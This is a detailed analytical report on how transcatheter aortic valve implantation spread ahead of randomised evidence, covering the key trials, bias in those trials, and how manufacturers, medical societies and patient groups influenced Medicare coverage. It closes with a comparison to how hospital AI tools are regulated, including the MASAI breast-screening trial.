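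These doctors judged patients by age, but the trials sorted them by surgical risk. In 2014, no large trial had reported on 80-year-olds at low surgical risk. The doctors' guess about those patients proved broadly right when UK TAVI, whose patients averaged 81, found no disadvantage to TAVI after a year. That result does not make their decision well founded, because the same reasoning would have supported implanting the valve through the chest.

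### Patients under 65 and the guidelines

Use of TAVI in younger patients is still ahead of the trial evidence. Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in a large American hospital database that, by 2021, TAVI accounted for almost half of the valve replacements in patients under 65 with isolated aortic stenosis. Some of these patients had other illnesses that made surgery dangerous, as did most TAVI patients of that age ten years earlier. Such illnesses are unlikely to explain the whole share, because the FDA had approved TAVI for low-risk patients in 2019 without setting a minimum age.

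That use is hard to reconcile with the main American guideline. In 2020, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended surgery for patients under 65 unless their life expectancy was short or surgery was too risky. European guidelines set a higher age cutoff.

| Guideline | Surgery generally preferred | TAVI generally preferred |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Under 65, or life expectancy over 20 years | Over 80, or life expectancy under 10 years |
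| Europe, 2021 | Under 75 and at low surgical risk | 75 or over, or at high surgical risk |
| Europe, 2025 | Under 70 and at low surgical risk | 70 or over, with a three-leaflet valve and suitable anatomy |

The American guideline treats both options as reasonable between 65 and 80. All these thresholds assume that a patient is suitable for either treatment.

The average age of patients in PARTNER 3 and Evolut Low Risk was 73 or 74. Europe's first age threshold was slightly above that average, and the one adopted in 2025 is slightly below it. The American guideline allows TAVI from age 65, eight or nine years below the average. When that threshold was chosen, the low-risk trials had at most two years of published results.

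No trial has identified an age at which surgery becomes the better choice. The guideline writers combined the trial results with estimates of how long patients live and how long tissue valves last. This is sensible, but it means the difference between 65 and 70 reflects judgement more than data.

The trials contain little information about people below either age. If ages in PARTNER 3 were roughly normally distributed, about 80 of its 1,000 patients were under 65, or 40 in each treatment group. UK TAVI and DEDICATE admitted nobody under 65. Even if investigators pooled the younger patients from every trial, they would have few deaths to compare after five years.

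### Bicuspid valves

Both manufacturers' pivotal low-risk trials excluded patients with bicuspid valves, but American doctors treated them anyway. Raj Makkar and colleagues (2019) found 2,726 such patients among about 82,000 who received a Sapien 3 valve between 2015 and 2018.

Researchers matched patients with bicuspid (two-leaflet) valves to similar patients with three-leaflet valves. After a year, 10.5% of the bicuspid group and 12.0% of the other group had died, a difference that could be due to chance. Within 30 days, 2.5% of the bicuspid group had a stroke, compared with 1.6% of the other group. Emergency conversion to open surgery was rare but about twice as common in the bicuspid group.

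These results are reassuring about survival after TAVI, but they do not show whether someone with a bicuspid valve should choose TAVI or surgery, because the registry compared TAVI patients only with other TAVI patients. Doctors had also presumably turned away patients whose valves looked hardest to treat. NOTION-2 did compare TAVI with surgery in bicuspid valves, and the few events it recorded did not favour TAVI. The 2025 European guideline accordingly limits its general recommendation of TAVI to three-leaflet valves.

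### When the first valve has to be replaced

The case for caution in younger patients depends on what happens when a TAVI valve fails. *Six-year outcomes after transcatheter vs surgical aortic valve replacement in low-risk patients* (Sticchi, 2026) described the six-year results as the Evolut trial's first sign that repeat procedures are more common after TAVI than after surgery.

If the first valve is infected or leaves no room to fit a second one safely, a surgeon has to remove it. An international group led by Vinayak Bapat studied 269 such operations performed from 2009 to 2020. Of these patients, 13.1% died within 30 days and 28.5% within a year. By comparison, 3% to 4% of patients die around the time of a first surgical valve replacement.

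The comparison exaggerates the danger for a typical low-risk patient. Many people in Bapat's series had an infected valve, and many had received TAVI when doctors still reserved it for the very ill. The series also doesn't show how many implanted valves will need removing, because it includes only patients whose valves were removed. But a patient who has TAVI at 60 may be 75 when the valve fails, and removal will then be riskier than surgery would have been at 60.

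Anteris Technologies' *The $10B TAVR Market Grew. Why Are Most Patients Still Untreated?* (2026) cites the American College of Cardiology as saying that the valves' durability beyond ten years is unknown and that planning for a patient's lifetime should begin with the first procedure. Anteris is developing a rival valve, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing ones, but the point about planning is right. Before choosing the first valve, a doctor should check whether a second would fit inside it.

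### Severe stenosis without symptoms

The steps came in a better order for patients without symptoms. Investigators ran a large trial, the FDA then approved the new use, and Medicare agreed to pay on the condition that more data be collected. There is still a dispute over what the trial showed.

According to the American College of Cardiology's *EARLY TAVR and EVOLVED* (2024), the EARLY TAVR trial randomly assigned 901 patients at 75 American and Canadian centres, 455 to immediate TAVI through the groin and 446 to surveillance. Doctors replaced the valves of patients under surveillance if symptoms or another reason for treatment appeared. The patients in the trial were 76 years old on average, and 83.6% were at low surgical risk. The median follow-up was 3.8 years.

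| EARLY TAVR outcome | Early TAVI | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, stroke or unplanned cardiovascular admission | 26.8% | 45.3% |
| Death | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Stroke | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Unplanned cardiovascular admission | 20.9% | 41.7% |

Doctors had to treat between five and six patients early to spare one of them an event in the composite. Most of that benefit came from fewer hospital admissions. The differences in deaths and strokes were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

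*Evaluation of TAVR Compared to Surveillance for Patients With Asymptomatic Severe Aortic* (American College of Cardiology, 2024) reports that 87% of patients in the surveillance group had their valve replaced during the trial. Cardiac Interventions Today gives 95.2%, but that figure covers only patients who were still alive. Half of these replacements took place within about 11 months. The trial therefore compared immediate TAVI with slightly delayed TAVI.

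Defenders of early treatment argue that this shows waiting has little benefit, because almost everyone needs the valve soon and nobody can predict who will deteriorate suddenly. The patients who waited also had a worse quality of life after two years and did worse on measures of heart function. Philippe Généreux, the trial's lead investigator, and his colleagues report that complications of the procedure were about as common in the surveillance patients who later had a valve as in the early group.

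Critics read the same results as showing that surveillance mostly worked, because patients got their valve when they needed it and were no more likely to die. They also question the composite endpoint, which excluded the planned hospital stay for TAVI that every patient in the early group had. It did count a surveillance patient's admission for breathlessness, even if doctors then replaced the valve successfully, as the strategy intended.

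Patients and doctors knew who had received a valve, which could have affected decisions about hospital admission. For example, a doctor may be quicker to admit a breathless patient whose valve is untreated. According to Cardiac Interventions Today, the committee that classified the events also knew. Edwards funded the trial, which used only the company's own valve and enrolled mainly White patients with suitable anatomy.

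The short delay weakens one argument for early treatment and one against it. If most patients receive a valve within about a year anyway, early treatment uses up only about a year of the valve's life, which matters little at 76, but it also spares them only that year of risk. The results justify offering early TAVI to patients like those in the trial, for whom an unplanned admission with heart failure is a real harm. But the results do not show that a patient who prefers careful monitoring is risking an early death.

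DocWire News' *EARLY TAVR for Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis Slices Adverse Outcomes in Half* suggests choosing patients more narrowly. The ideal candidate would have a low risk from the procedure, room for a second valve later, and a high chance of deteriorating without treatment. Doctors do not yet have a reliable way to identify who is likely to deteriorate.

Results from other trials are mixed. EVOLVED randomised 224 symptom-free patients with scarred heart muscle to early valve replacement or usual care. Death or an unplanned admission related to stenosis occurred in 18% of the early replacement group and 23% of the usual care group, a difference that could be due to chance. But EVOLVED was too small to exclude a benefit as large as the one in EARLY TAVR, so the two trials' differing conclusions may not leave as large a gap in knowledge as HMP Global Learning Network described.

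The American College of Cardiology's *Does Early Surgery For Patients With Severe AS Lower CV Mortality Risk?* (2026) reports ten-year results from the RECOVERY trial, which randomised 145 symptom-free patients with very severe stenosis. Those who had early surgery were less likely to die from the operation or from cardiovascular disease. This supports early treatment when stenosis is very severe, but the trial was small and did not test TAVI.

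### Moderate stenosis

Treating moderate stenosis would be the largest extension of TAVI yet. Guidelines advise scanning these patients by ultrasound every year or two and not replacing the valve until the narrowing becomes severe. According to Edwards Lifesciences' *Edwards’ Structural Heart Leadership Demonstrated Through Expanding Body of Scientific Evidence* (2026), about half of patients with moderate stenosis have at least one feature that puts them at higher risk.

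The first randomised trial, TAVR UNLOAD, enrolled 178 patients who had moderate stenosis and a weakened heart (American College of Cardiology, 2024). All received drugs for heart failure, and investigators randomly assigned some to TAVI as well and the rest to surveillance. They compared each TAVI patient with each surveillance patient, first on death and then, if that did not show which had done better, on less serious outcomes. The TAVI patient did better 1.31 times as often as the surveillance patient. The confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.88, so the result is consistent with no difference.

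Death rates were almost the same in the two groups after a median of 23 months. Cardiac Interventions Today reported that more than 40% of the surveillance group had TAVI during the trial, mostly because their stenosis had become severe. This made it harder to detect a difference between the groups in a trial that was already small. Généreux, Makkar and a colleague wrote in an editorial that the trial left open whether TAVI would help patients with moderate stenosis and normal heart function.

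Généreux and Makkar were also among the investigators of PROGRESS, which tested that question. The trial randomised 744 patients in six countries to a Sapien 3 valve or surveillance (Généreux, Makkar and colleagues, 2026, *TAVR in Patients with Moderate Aortic Stenosis with At-Risk Features*). According to Valley Health's *PROGRESS CAP*, the main entry criteria were an age of at least 65, moderate stenosis, and either symptoms or signs of heart damage. The patients' mean age was 78, and 45.6% were at low surgical risk. More than 95% had symptoms, and more than 90% had normal left ventricular function.

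The share of patients who died or had a heart failure event within two years was about seven percentage points lower with TAVI than with surveillance. Heart failure admissions were 7.4% with TAVI and 14.9% with surveillance, but 8.4% of TAVI patients died, compared with 7.3% of those under surveillance. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the effect of TAVI on deaths between about three fewer and five more per hundred patients.

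The procedure itself was fairly safe. Nobody died or had a disabling stroke within 30 days, although 5.9% of patients had a major complication, according to *A Trial Tested Replacing Heart Valves Before Narrowing Turns Severe* (2026), an article on the health news site Fitness, Health and Nutrition.

Many patients in the surveillance group again had a new valve soon, 27% within one year and 57% within two (dpa-AFX (2026)). Treating 100 patients early therefore meant about 43 additional valves within two years and about seven fewer patients with an event. Some of those 43 people would have needed a valve soon afterwards, but others might have gone years without one or died of something else first.

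Many of these patients may have been close to the stage at which doctors would treat them anyway. Their disease progressed rapidly, nearly all had symptoms, and their average valve area was 1.2 square centimetres, not far above the usual cut-off of 1.0 for severe stenosis. The results are therefore a weak guide for someone with moderate stenosis who feels well and has no sign of heart damage.

TAVI patients' scores for symptoms and daily life rose by about 15 points on a 100-point scale within a month. Surveillance patients who later received a valve gained about 22 points. These gains are consistent with a real benefit, but patients knew when they had received a valve and may have expected to feel better. Zimmet, commenting on TAVR UNLOAD, doubted similar improvements for that reason. The drop in heart failure admissions is more convincing, though knowing which treatment a patient had received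 could also affect decisions to admit them. Heart failure events in PROGRESS included those without a hospital stay, which left more room for judgement.

Edwards also funded PROGRESS, and the valve is not approved for moderate stenosis. The investigators plan to follow patients for up to ten years. For now, the trial supports considering TAVI for older patients with both symptoms and moderate stenosis, but there is no evidence so far that it helps them live longer.

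### What waiting would have cost

Defenders of early adoption usually argue that doctors could not have waited for ten-year results without letting patients die. This is true for inoperable patients. Even with TAVI, most patients in PARTNER 1B died within five years, so a ten-year study would have had few people left to follow.

A ban on sales until the first randomised trial reported in 2010 would have prevented the harms of early use, but it would also have denied patients the benefits. If all 8,716 people treated in 11 European countries by the end of 2009 had been inoperable, and had benefited as much as the patients in PARTNER, TAVI would have prevented between 1,100 and 1,700 deaths within a year. The true number was lower, because some could have had surgery and others received the valve through the chest, but it was probably not small.

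Waiting does less harm when surgery is a good alternative. A low-risk patient who could not have TAVI in 2019 would usually have faced a harder recovery from surgery and perhaps a slightly higher risk of death in the first year. Evolut Low Risk finished enrolling in 2019, so its full ten-year results cannot be available before 2029. A ten-year delay would have meant open-heart surgery for hundreds of thousands of people, and some older patients would probably have refused it and gone untreated.

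Such a delay would do less harm to people under 65, because surgery is safest for them. They also have the most years in which a valve can fail. In 2019, regulators could have approved TAVI for low-risk patients above a certain age and required a separate trial for younger ones. Older patients would have lost nothing, and there would now be several years of randomised results for younger patients.

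## How far did manufacturers and professional societies set the pace?

When regulators approved TAVI for low-risk patients in 2019, they did not require a separate trial in people under 65. The manufacturers had little commercial reason to run one, because they could already sell their valves for low-risk patients of any age. A trial in younger people could not have widened the market and might have shrunk it.

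### Who chose the next group of patients

A manufacturer can influence the pace at several points. It chooses which patients to study next, helps design the trial and pays for it, trains doctors, applies for approval and asks insurers to pay. Regulators and insurers can refuse, but they are usually responding to a company's proposal.

Companies sponsored nearly all the studies that CMS approved under its TAVI rule. Edwards Lifesciences funded EARLY TAVR, in patients without symptoms, and PROGRESS, in patients with moderate stenosis. A positive result in either trial could add a large new group of patients. At a conference in June 2026, the company's chief executive spoke of the "many structural heart patients who remain untreated today".

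A sponsor can also decline to study a group, as PARTNER's reportedly did with inoperable patients who needed the route through the chest.

Choosing a profitable group does not necessarily go against patients' interests, since people with untreated stenosis may need a valve. Commercial influence is a more plausible explanation for why nobody ran certain trials, such as a large one in patients under 65 or a comparison of TAVI with mechanical valves. This is still an inference, because the companies may have doubted that they could recruit enough young patients.

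There would have been far less evidence without industry money. The six company trials that compared TAVI with surgery and supported the FDA's approvals enrolled 7,740 patients. UK TAVI and DEDICATE, the two trials funded mainly by public or charitable bodies, enrolled 2,327 between them. UK TAVI reported three years after the FDA approved TAVI for low-risk patients, and DEDICATE reported five years after.

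### Edwards's request to Medicare

Healthcare Dive reported that Edwards sold $4.5 billion of TAVI products in 2025, which was 74% of the company's sales.

In July 2025, Edwards asked CMS to reconsider the coverage rule, two months after the FDA approved the company's valve for patients without symptoms. CMS agreed to do so in December. MedTech Dive quoted a financial analyst's estimate that a third of people with severe stenosis have no symptoms, and reported that analysts expected wider coverage to increase use.

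In its comment to CMS the next month, Edwards Lifesciences (2026) asked CMS to pay for these patients, end coverage with evidence development altogether, and make the registry voluntary. It also wanted CMS to let a single specialist assess a patient and let heart teams decide which of their members should operate.

The company also asked CMS to cover "aortic valve stenosis" instead of symptomatic stenosis. With that wording, Medicare payment could have followed any later FDA approval in stenosis without a new coverage decision. Edwards was then running PROGRESS, a trial in moderate stenosis, so the change could have helped it there too. The letter did not give that as a reason, but it did call for a policy that would anticipate patients' future needs.

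Some of the company's arguments were reasonable. It reported that only 0.4% of TAVI procedures now turn into open surgery, and that having to schedule a surgeon and a cardiologist together delays urgent cases.

Edwards was less careful with the evidence for early treatment. Its letter described EARLY TAVR's main outcome as death, stroke or heart failure hospitalisation, but the trial counted unplanned admissions for any cardiovascular cause. Admissions for heart failure alone were much rarer, at 5.3% with early TAVI and 12.0% with surveillance, according to the Global Coalition on Aging's *Modernizing Medicare Coverage*. Edwards also cited a pooled analysis of four trials, which found that early valve replacement cut deaths by 28%. But at least one of the four tested surgery, and EARLY TAVR itself found no clear difference in deaths.

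In another comparison in the letter, patients who arrived with sudden, severe symptoms were about three times as likely to die in the year after valve replacement as those treated while stable. This comparison has a more basic flaw. It leaves out everyone under surveillance who stayed well, so it cannot show how much risk a patient takes by waiting.

*Edwards’ request for broader TAVR Medicare coverage gets pushback* (Kelly, 2026) reports that several medical groups supported the request and some doctors advised against it. The argument centred on the EARLY TAVR trial.

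CMS announced its decision 14 months after the request. It ended the evidence condition for patients with symptoms, as Edwards wanted, but kept it for patients without symptoms. When CMS proposed this in June, an analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive expected the condition to slow growth in this new group but not to be a major barrier.

Edwards had a documented influence on when CMS reviewed the rule and which patients it considered. Its influence on the rule's content is harder to establish, because other organisations asked for many of the same changes and CMS refused one of the company's main requests.

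Doctors and their professional societies, not manufacturers, started the earlier reviews. The ACC and the STS requested the 2012 rule. Three Californian doctors prompted the review that led to the 2019 revision, because they thought the volume minimums kept smaller hospitals from offering TAVI (Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules*).

### Bias in the randomised trials

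In *Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Barili, Brophy and colleagues (2023) looked for differences that arose between the TAVI and surgery groups after randomisation. They examined eight trials with 8,849 patients (PARTNER 1A, 2A and 3, CoreValve US, SURTAVI, Evolut Low Risk, NOTION and UK TAVI), and the imbalances were all in the same direction.

| Problem | Share of all patients | Rate with TAVI as a percentage of the rate with surgery |
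|---|---|---|
| Did not have the assigned treatment | 4.2% | 16% |
| Lost to follow-up | 4.8% on average at each follow-up | 39% |
| Had an extra procedure | 10.4% | 27% |
| Had extra treatment of the coronary arteries | 7.5% | 40% |

A surgeon who has opened the chest may also bypass a blocked coronary artery or repair another valve. Across the trials, 16.5% of surgical patients had extra procedures, compared with 4.6% of TAVI patients. These procedures make the operation riskier at first but may protect the patient later. Barili and colleagues cite an FDA analysis of PARTNER 1A in which surgical patients who had extra procedures were 1.9 times as likely to die.

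The trial investigators answered these criticisms in *Major TAVI Studies Have ‘Methodological Issues,’ INTEGRITTY Group Contends* (O'Riordan, 2023). David Cohen, who worked on the PARTNER and CoreValve trials, said the trials compared two strategies as doctors would use them, not one valve with another. Michael Reardon, who led SURTAVI, said that leaving diseased coronary arteries untreated is itself a risk. These are good answers for a patient who also has coronary disease, but they matter less to someone who needs only a valve and wants to know the risk of that operation alone.

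Barili and colleagues did not estimate how far the imbalances changed the results, and wrote that even the direction of the effect was uncertain without data on individual patients. As a rough calculation, if the extra procedures multiply the risk of death by 1.9 and 16.5% of surgical patients have them, they raise the surgical death rate by about 15%. Without them, the one-year death rate after surgery in PARTNER 3 would have been about 2.2% instead of 2.5%, still above the 1.0% after TAVI. The true effect is probably smaller, because patients who need extra procedures tend to be sicker.

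More patients abandoned surgery than TAVI because many had joined the trials hoping for TAVI. Tsuyoshi Kaneko, a surgeon involved in the PARTNER trials, recalled several who withdrew when they were assigned to surgery. Once the FDA had approved TAVI for high-risk patients, Reardon said, an intermediate-risk patient who wanted it outside a trial "just had to find a cardiologist and surgeon who would deem you high risk".

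His remark describes a weakness in staged introduction as well as in the trials, because each approval made it harder to keep the next group of patients in a randomised comparison. The remark also suggests that some doctors were willing to stretch a patient's risk category, which was partly a matter of judgement.

Cohen considered loss to follow-up the most serious of the problems. It rose from 1.4% of patients at one year to 8.9% at five, and in some trials it reached about 20% of the surgical group. He suspected that surgical patients felt less committed because they had received the standard treatment. American investigators also lack a good national death registry for checking on patients who drop out of contact.

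Suppose 10% of the patients whose outcomes are known have died in each group, and investigators have lost track of 10% of TAVI patients and 20% of surgical patients. If the missing patients died at half the rate of the others, the true death rates would be 9.5% after TAVI and 9.0% after surgery. If they died at twice the rate, the true rates would be 11% and 12%. The missing patients could shift the comparison by half a percentage point against TAVI or by one point in its favour. These shifts are small compared with the early benefits of TAVI in inoperable patients, but they matter when the long-term difference in deaths is two or three points.

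Reardon pointed to EXTEND, which used Medicare claims to check the outcomes of CoreValve US and SURTAVI. It found effects in the same direction as the trials did, and of similar size. This is reassuring about those two trials but leaves the question open for the others.

Other reviewers have judged much the same trials differently. *Long-Term Outcomes of Transcatheter vs Surgical Aortic Valve Replacement* rates six of seven at low risk of bias, while *Comparing outcomes of TAVI and SAVR* finds "some concerns" in all seven of its trials. *Evaluating long-term outcomes and the impact of small aortic annulus* rates five of eight at high risk, partly because of missing data. Barili and colleagues put seven of their eight at high risk. Most of the team worked in heart surgery departments, although Barili told O'Riordan that he strongly believes in TAVI.

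One of the seven trials, UK TAVI, had public funding. The imbalances therefore probably come more from comparing open-heart surgery with a treatment that patients prefer than from who paid for the trial.

### Company-funded and publicly funded results

Publicly funded trials found early benefits from TAVI at least as large as those in company-funded trials. For example, TAVI's advantage in deaths at one year was larger in DEDICATE, which was publicly funded, than in PARTNER 3, which was funded by a manufacturer. This suggests that companies did not greatly exaggerate the early benefits.

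The higher death rate among DEDICATE's surgical patients explains much of that difference. Dayan, Kaul and Shah (2026), in *Transcatheter vs surgical aortic valve implantation*, contrast DEDICATE's rate of 6.2% with rates of 1% to 3% in the two company trials of low-risk patients. PARTNER 3's investigators chose their patients more strictly, and Jørgensen, Thyregod and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Risk TAVR Trials*, attribute the trial's excellent results to that selection. Martin Leon, one of the PARTNER trials' leaders, co-wrote that paper.

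Later results are less favourable to TAVI under both kinds of funding. At five years, the risk of stroke in UK TAVI was 78% higher after TAVI than after surgery (confidence interval 16% to 173%). Dayan and colleagues took this figure from a report of then-unpublished results. In PARTNER 3 and Evolut Low Risk, death or disabling stroke was also more common after TAVI at six or seven years, although chance could explain either difference.

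There is little sign that company funding changed the basic early result, although the trials were too few, and their valves and patients too different, to rule out a modest effect. The influence of funding on which patients and valves the trials covered is much easier to establish. For example, PARTNER 3 excluded people with bicuspid valves, while NOTION-2 found a possible problem in that group.

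Individual investigators, including Cribier and Leon, also disclosed financial ties to manufacturers. These ties gave them a reason to favour the treatment, but the disclosures do not show whether this affected their judgement.

### What surgeons and cardiologists stood to gain

CMS's draft rule of February 2012 "tracks closely" with the request from the ACC and the STS, according to Citeline's *Transcatheter Valve Coverage Proposal Reflects Stricter Medicare Environment*. The final rule guaranteed both cardiologists and surgeons a part in every procedure that Medicare paid for. It also required hospitals to join a registry, and the one CMS approved belonged to the two societies.

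Their influence on that rule is at least as well documented as Edwards's influence on the 2026 revision. Their motives are less clear, because joint operating served a medical purpose and also protected surgeons' share of the work. The requirement became harder to justify on medical grounds as emergency surgery grew rarer, but it stayed in the rule for 14 years.

The registry also brought in money. The Alliance for Aging Research (2026), an advocacy group, told CMS that each hospital paid $25,000 to join and $10,000 a year after that, and that 860 hospitals took part. At those rates, the annual fees come to $8.6 million. The Alliance also claimed that the ACC's foundation makes tens of millions of dollars a year from all its registries combined. The societies also sell manufacturers data on their own valves.

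The annual fee is a bigger burden for small programmes. It works out at $50 per patient for a hospital that treats 200 patients a year, and $500 for one that treats 20. Neither sum is large compared with the price of a valve, though a small hospital also has to pay staff to fill in an 11-page form for each patient.

The Alliance objected to the societies' control of the registry as well as to the fees. It said the societies appoint the advisers who decide what data to collect and determine who may analyse the data, while CMS has no direct access. This control could let the societies suppress findings that embarrass their members. Yet Vemulapalli and Kumbhani used the same registry to show that low-volume hospitals and operators had worse results, which must have been unwelcome to many members.

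The American College of Cardiology noted that CMS's June 2026 proposal did not explicitly require hospitals to take part in a registry. The societies then asked CMS to make participation mandatory. Edwards Lifesciences had argued in January that a voluntary registry would be enough, because hospitals already voluntarily report over 95% of surgical valve replacements to the STS. This reporting rate is the best evidence for a voluntary system and gives less reason to fear that many hospitals would leave, though the few that left might be those with the worst results.

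Each side stood to gain from its own position. The societies would keep their registry's guaranteed membership, and Edwards would lose a condition that could slow sales. But Edwards had also benefited from the registry. The FDA had twice used registry data to extend treatment to new groups of patients, and in its letter the company credited registry reporting with helping to make this possible.

Surgeons also have an interest in the age at which guidelines recommend TAVI. Nine surgical societies endorsed the article by Dayan and colleagues, which argued that European guideline writers were wrong to lower the threshold from 75 to 70. All three writers declared no conflicts of interest. Such declarations help identify company payments, but they seldom cover a specialty's interest in keeping its patients. Two of the three writers are from cardiology departments, however, so the argument was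 not simply a defence of surgeons' work.

Their main point is sound. A 70-year-old can expect to live another 15 or 16 years, and the large trials in low-risk patients have followed them for at most seven. But, like Edwards, they overstated the certainty of a result when they wrote that PARTNER 3's seven-year result for death or disabling stroke "favoured SAVR" (surgery). The confidence interval ran from a 4% lower risk with TAVI to a 78% higher one.

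### Patient groups

Patient groups made many of the same requests as Edwards. The Alliance and the Global Coalition on Aging both asked CMS to cover patients without symptoms and to end coverage with evidence development. The Heart Valve Disease Policy Task Force (2026) welcomed the looser rules in the June proposal and objected to the evidence condition that remained for patients without symptoms. None of the three documents discloses who funds the group behind it.

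Groups that represent people with a deadly disease have their own reasons to want easier access to treatment, so similar requests are not evidence that a company paid for them. The Alliance, for example, argued at length that the rules were hardest on rural patients. But readers cannot judge the groups' independence without knowing who funds them.

The number of letters also makes support look broader than it was. The Alliance wrote to CMS in January, belonged to the task force that wrote on 13 July, and was one of the 20 organisations that signed another letter two days later.

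One of the Alliance's figures overstates how many patients went untreated. The Alliance told CMS that only 31% of eligible Americans had received TAVI, dividing the 72,991 procedures done in 2019 by an estimated 235,932 eligible patients. But 89,736 of those patients were at low surgical risk, and the FDA did not approve TAVI for them until August 2019. Excluding them raises the share to about half. Some of the remaining patients who did not receive TAVI would have had surgery, so they did not go untreated.

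### Edwards and JenaValve

Manufacturers can also affect the pace by buying their rivals. Edwards already owned JC Medical, which was developing a TAVI valve for aortic regurgitation, when it agreed to buy JenaValve. JenaValve was developing another valve for the same condition. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, sued to stop the purchase, arguing that it would put the only two such valves in American trials under one owner.

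A company that owned both valves would have had less reason to hurry the second to market or to keep improving the first. The claim that Edwards would have slowed either is a prediction based on its incentives. JenaValve was still a separate company in July 2026, when it commented to CMS.

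## Could AI used in hospitals be introduced the way TAVI was?

Hospital AI resembles TAVI more than most other uses of AI do. A program that reads scans or warns of a dangerous infection has patients, sites, operators and payers, so all five of TAVI's gates could apply to it. In 2026 some of the gates do apply, mostly in a weaker form.

### The gates that already exist

As with valves, the FDA decides which uses a company may sell an AI tool for, but it usually requires much less evidence. TAVI valves needed premarket approval. Most AI tools take a shorter route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, 1,553 had come through 510(k) and only 21 through premarket approval, according to *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, a tabulation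 by the advisory firm IntuitionLabs.

Few of these products have been tested in a published trial. In a census of 1,357 authorised devices, described by the medical reference service epocrates, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial and 12 had posted results. According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, Siontis and colleagues examined 903 devices and found that in almost a quarter of the applications, the manufacturer indicated that it had done no clinical performance study.

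An AI tool that hasn't been through a trial may still have been tested, because the manufacturer can run the software on thousands of stored scans with known diagnoses. There is no equivalent test for a valve. This may be enough for a program that measures the size of a heart chamber, but it cannot show what doctors do with the output or whether patients fare better.

Software also needs a rule for updates. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer states which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. By 2025 about 10% of new AI clearances included such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list*.

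For AI, the controls on operators and centres are mostly voluntary, and hospitals largely decide for themselves who uses a tool and how to check it. The American College of Radiology runs two voluntary programmes: a recognition scheme for imaging departments that manage AI well, and a registry called Assess-AI, which compares the output of imaging tools with radiologists' reports. If a radiologist saw the AI's output before writing the report, the report is not an independent check on it.

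DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers early studies in which a few clinicians first use a tool on real patients, before any large trial. Investigators should report how they trained the users, how often users followed the tool's advice, what errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study. The standard makes small studies easier to judge, but it does not require anyone to run one before a tool spreads.

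Payment is the weakest control on hospital AI, because Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed sum for an admission and the hospital buys its software out of that. There are exceptions, such as Viz.ai's software, which alerts specialists to a probable blocked artery in the brain. In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay up to $1,040 extra per patient for it, for a limited period. Unlike with TAVI, Medicare did not require hospitals to enter every patient in a registry.

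The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is testing possible rules on real products in a "regulatory sandbox" called the AI Airlock, where companies and officials work through cases that existing rules handle badly. Eleven innovators have completed it since 2024, and a third phase, on how to monitor tools after they are sold, opened on 6 October 2026 (MHRA's *AI Airlock*). MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) puts the Airlock's funding at £1.2 million a year until 2029. The Airlock helps officials write better rules, but companies do not have to go through it to sell a product.

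### The MASAI trial in breast screening

AI can undergo the same kind of testing as TAVI. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to that routine or to screening supported by Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

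The investigators published their results in stages, beginning with a safety check on the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was reassuring evidence that AI had not reduced detection.

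*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) came last and reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen, and they include those that screening missed.

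| MASAI outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

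AI would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed narrowly. Gommers, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledged that the study was too small to show that AI was better. The reduction in work is much more certain, because radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

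It is less clear how much the extra detection helped. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, so, apart from chance, the other 65 or so must be cancers that would have come to light after the two years or would never have caused trouble. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the extra detections a benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But some harmless cancers would fit that description too, and finding them would also raise the measured sensitivity. If AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women at later screening rounds.

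Even here, several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have adopted AI ahead of the evidence, largely because they are short of staff. Other randomised trials are still under way in Norway, Australia and the UK (ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*).

### A sepsis alert that spread first

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, introduced its sepsis warning system differently. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model repeatedly scored each inpatient's risk of it from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals could switch the model on in software they already had, and the FDA had not reviewed it.

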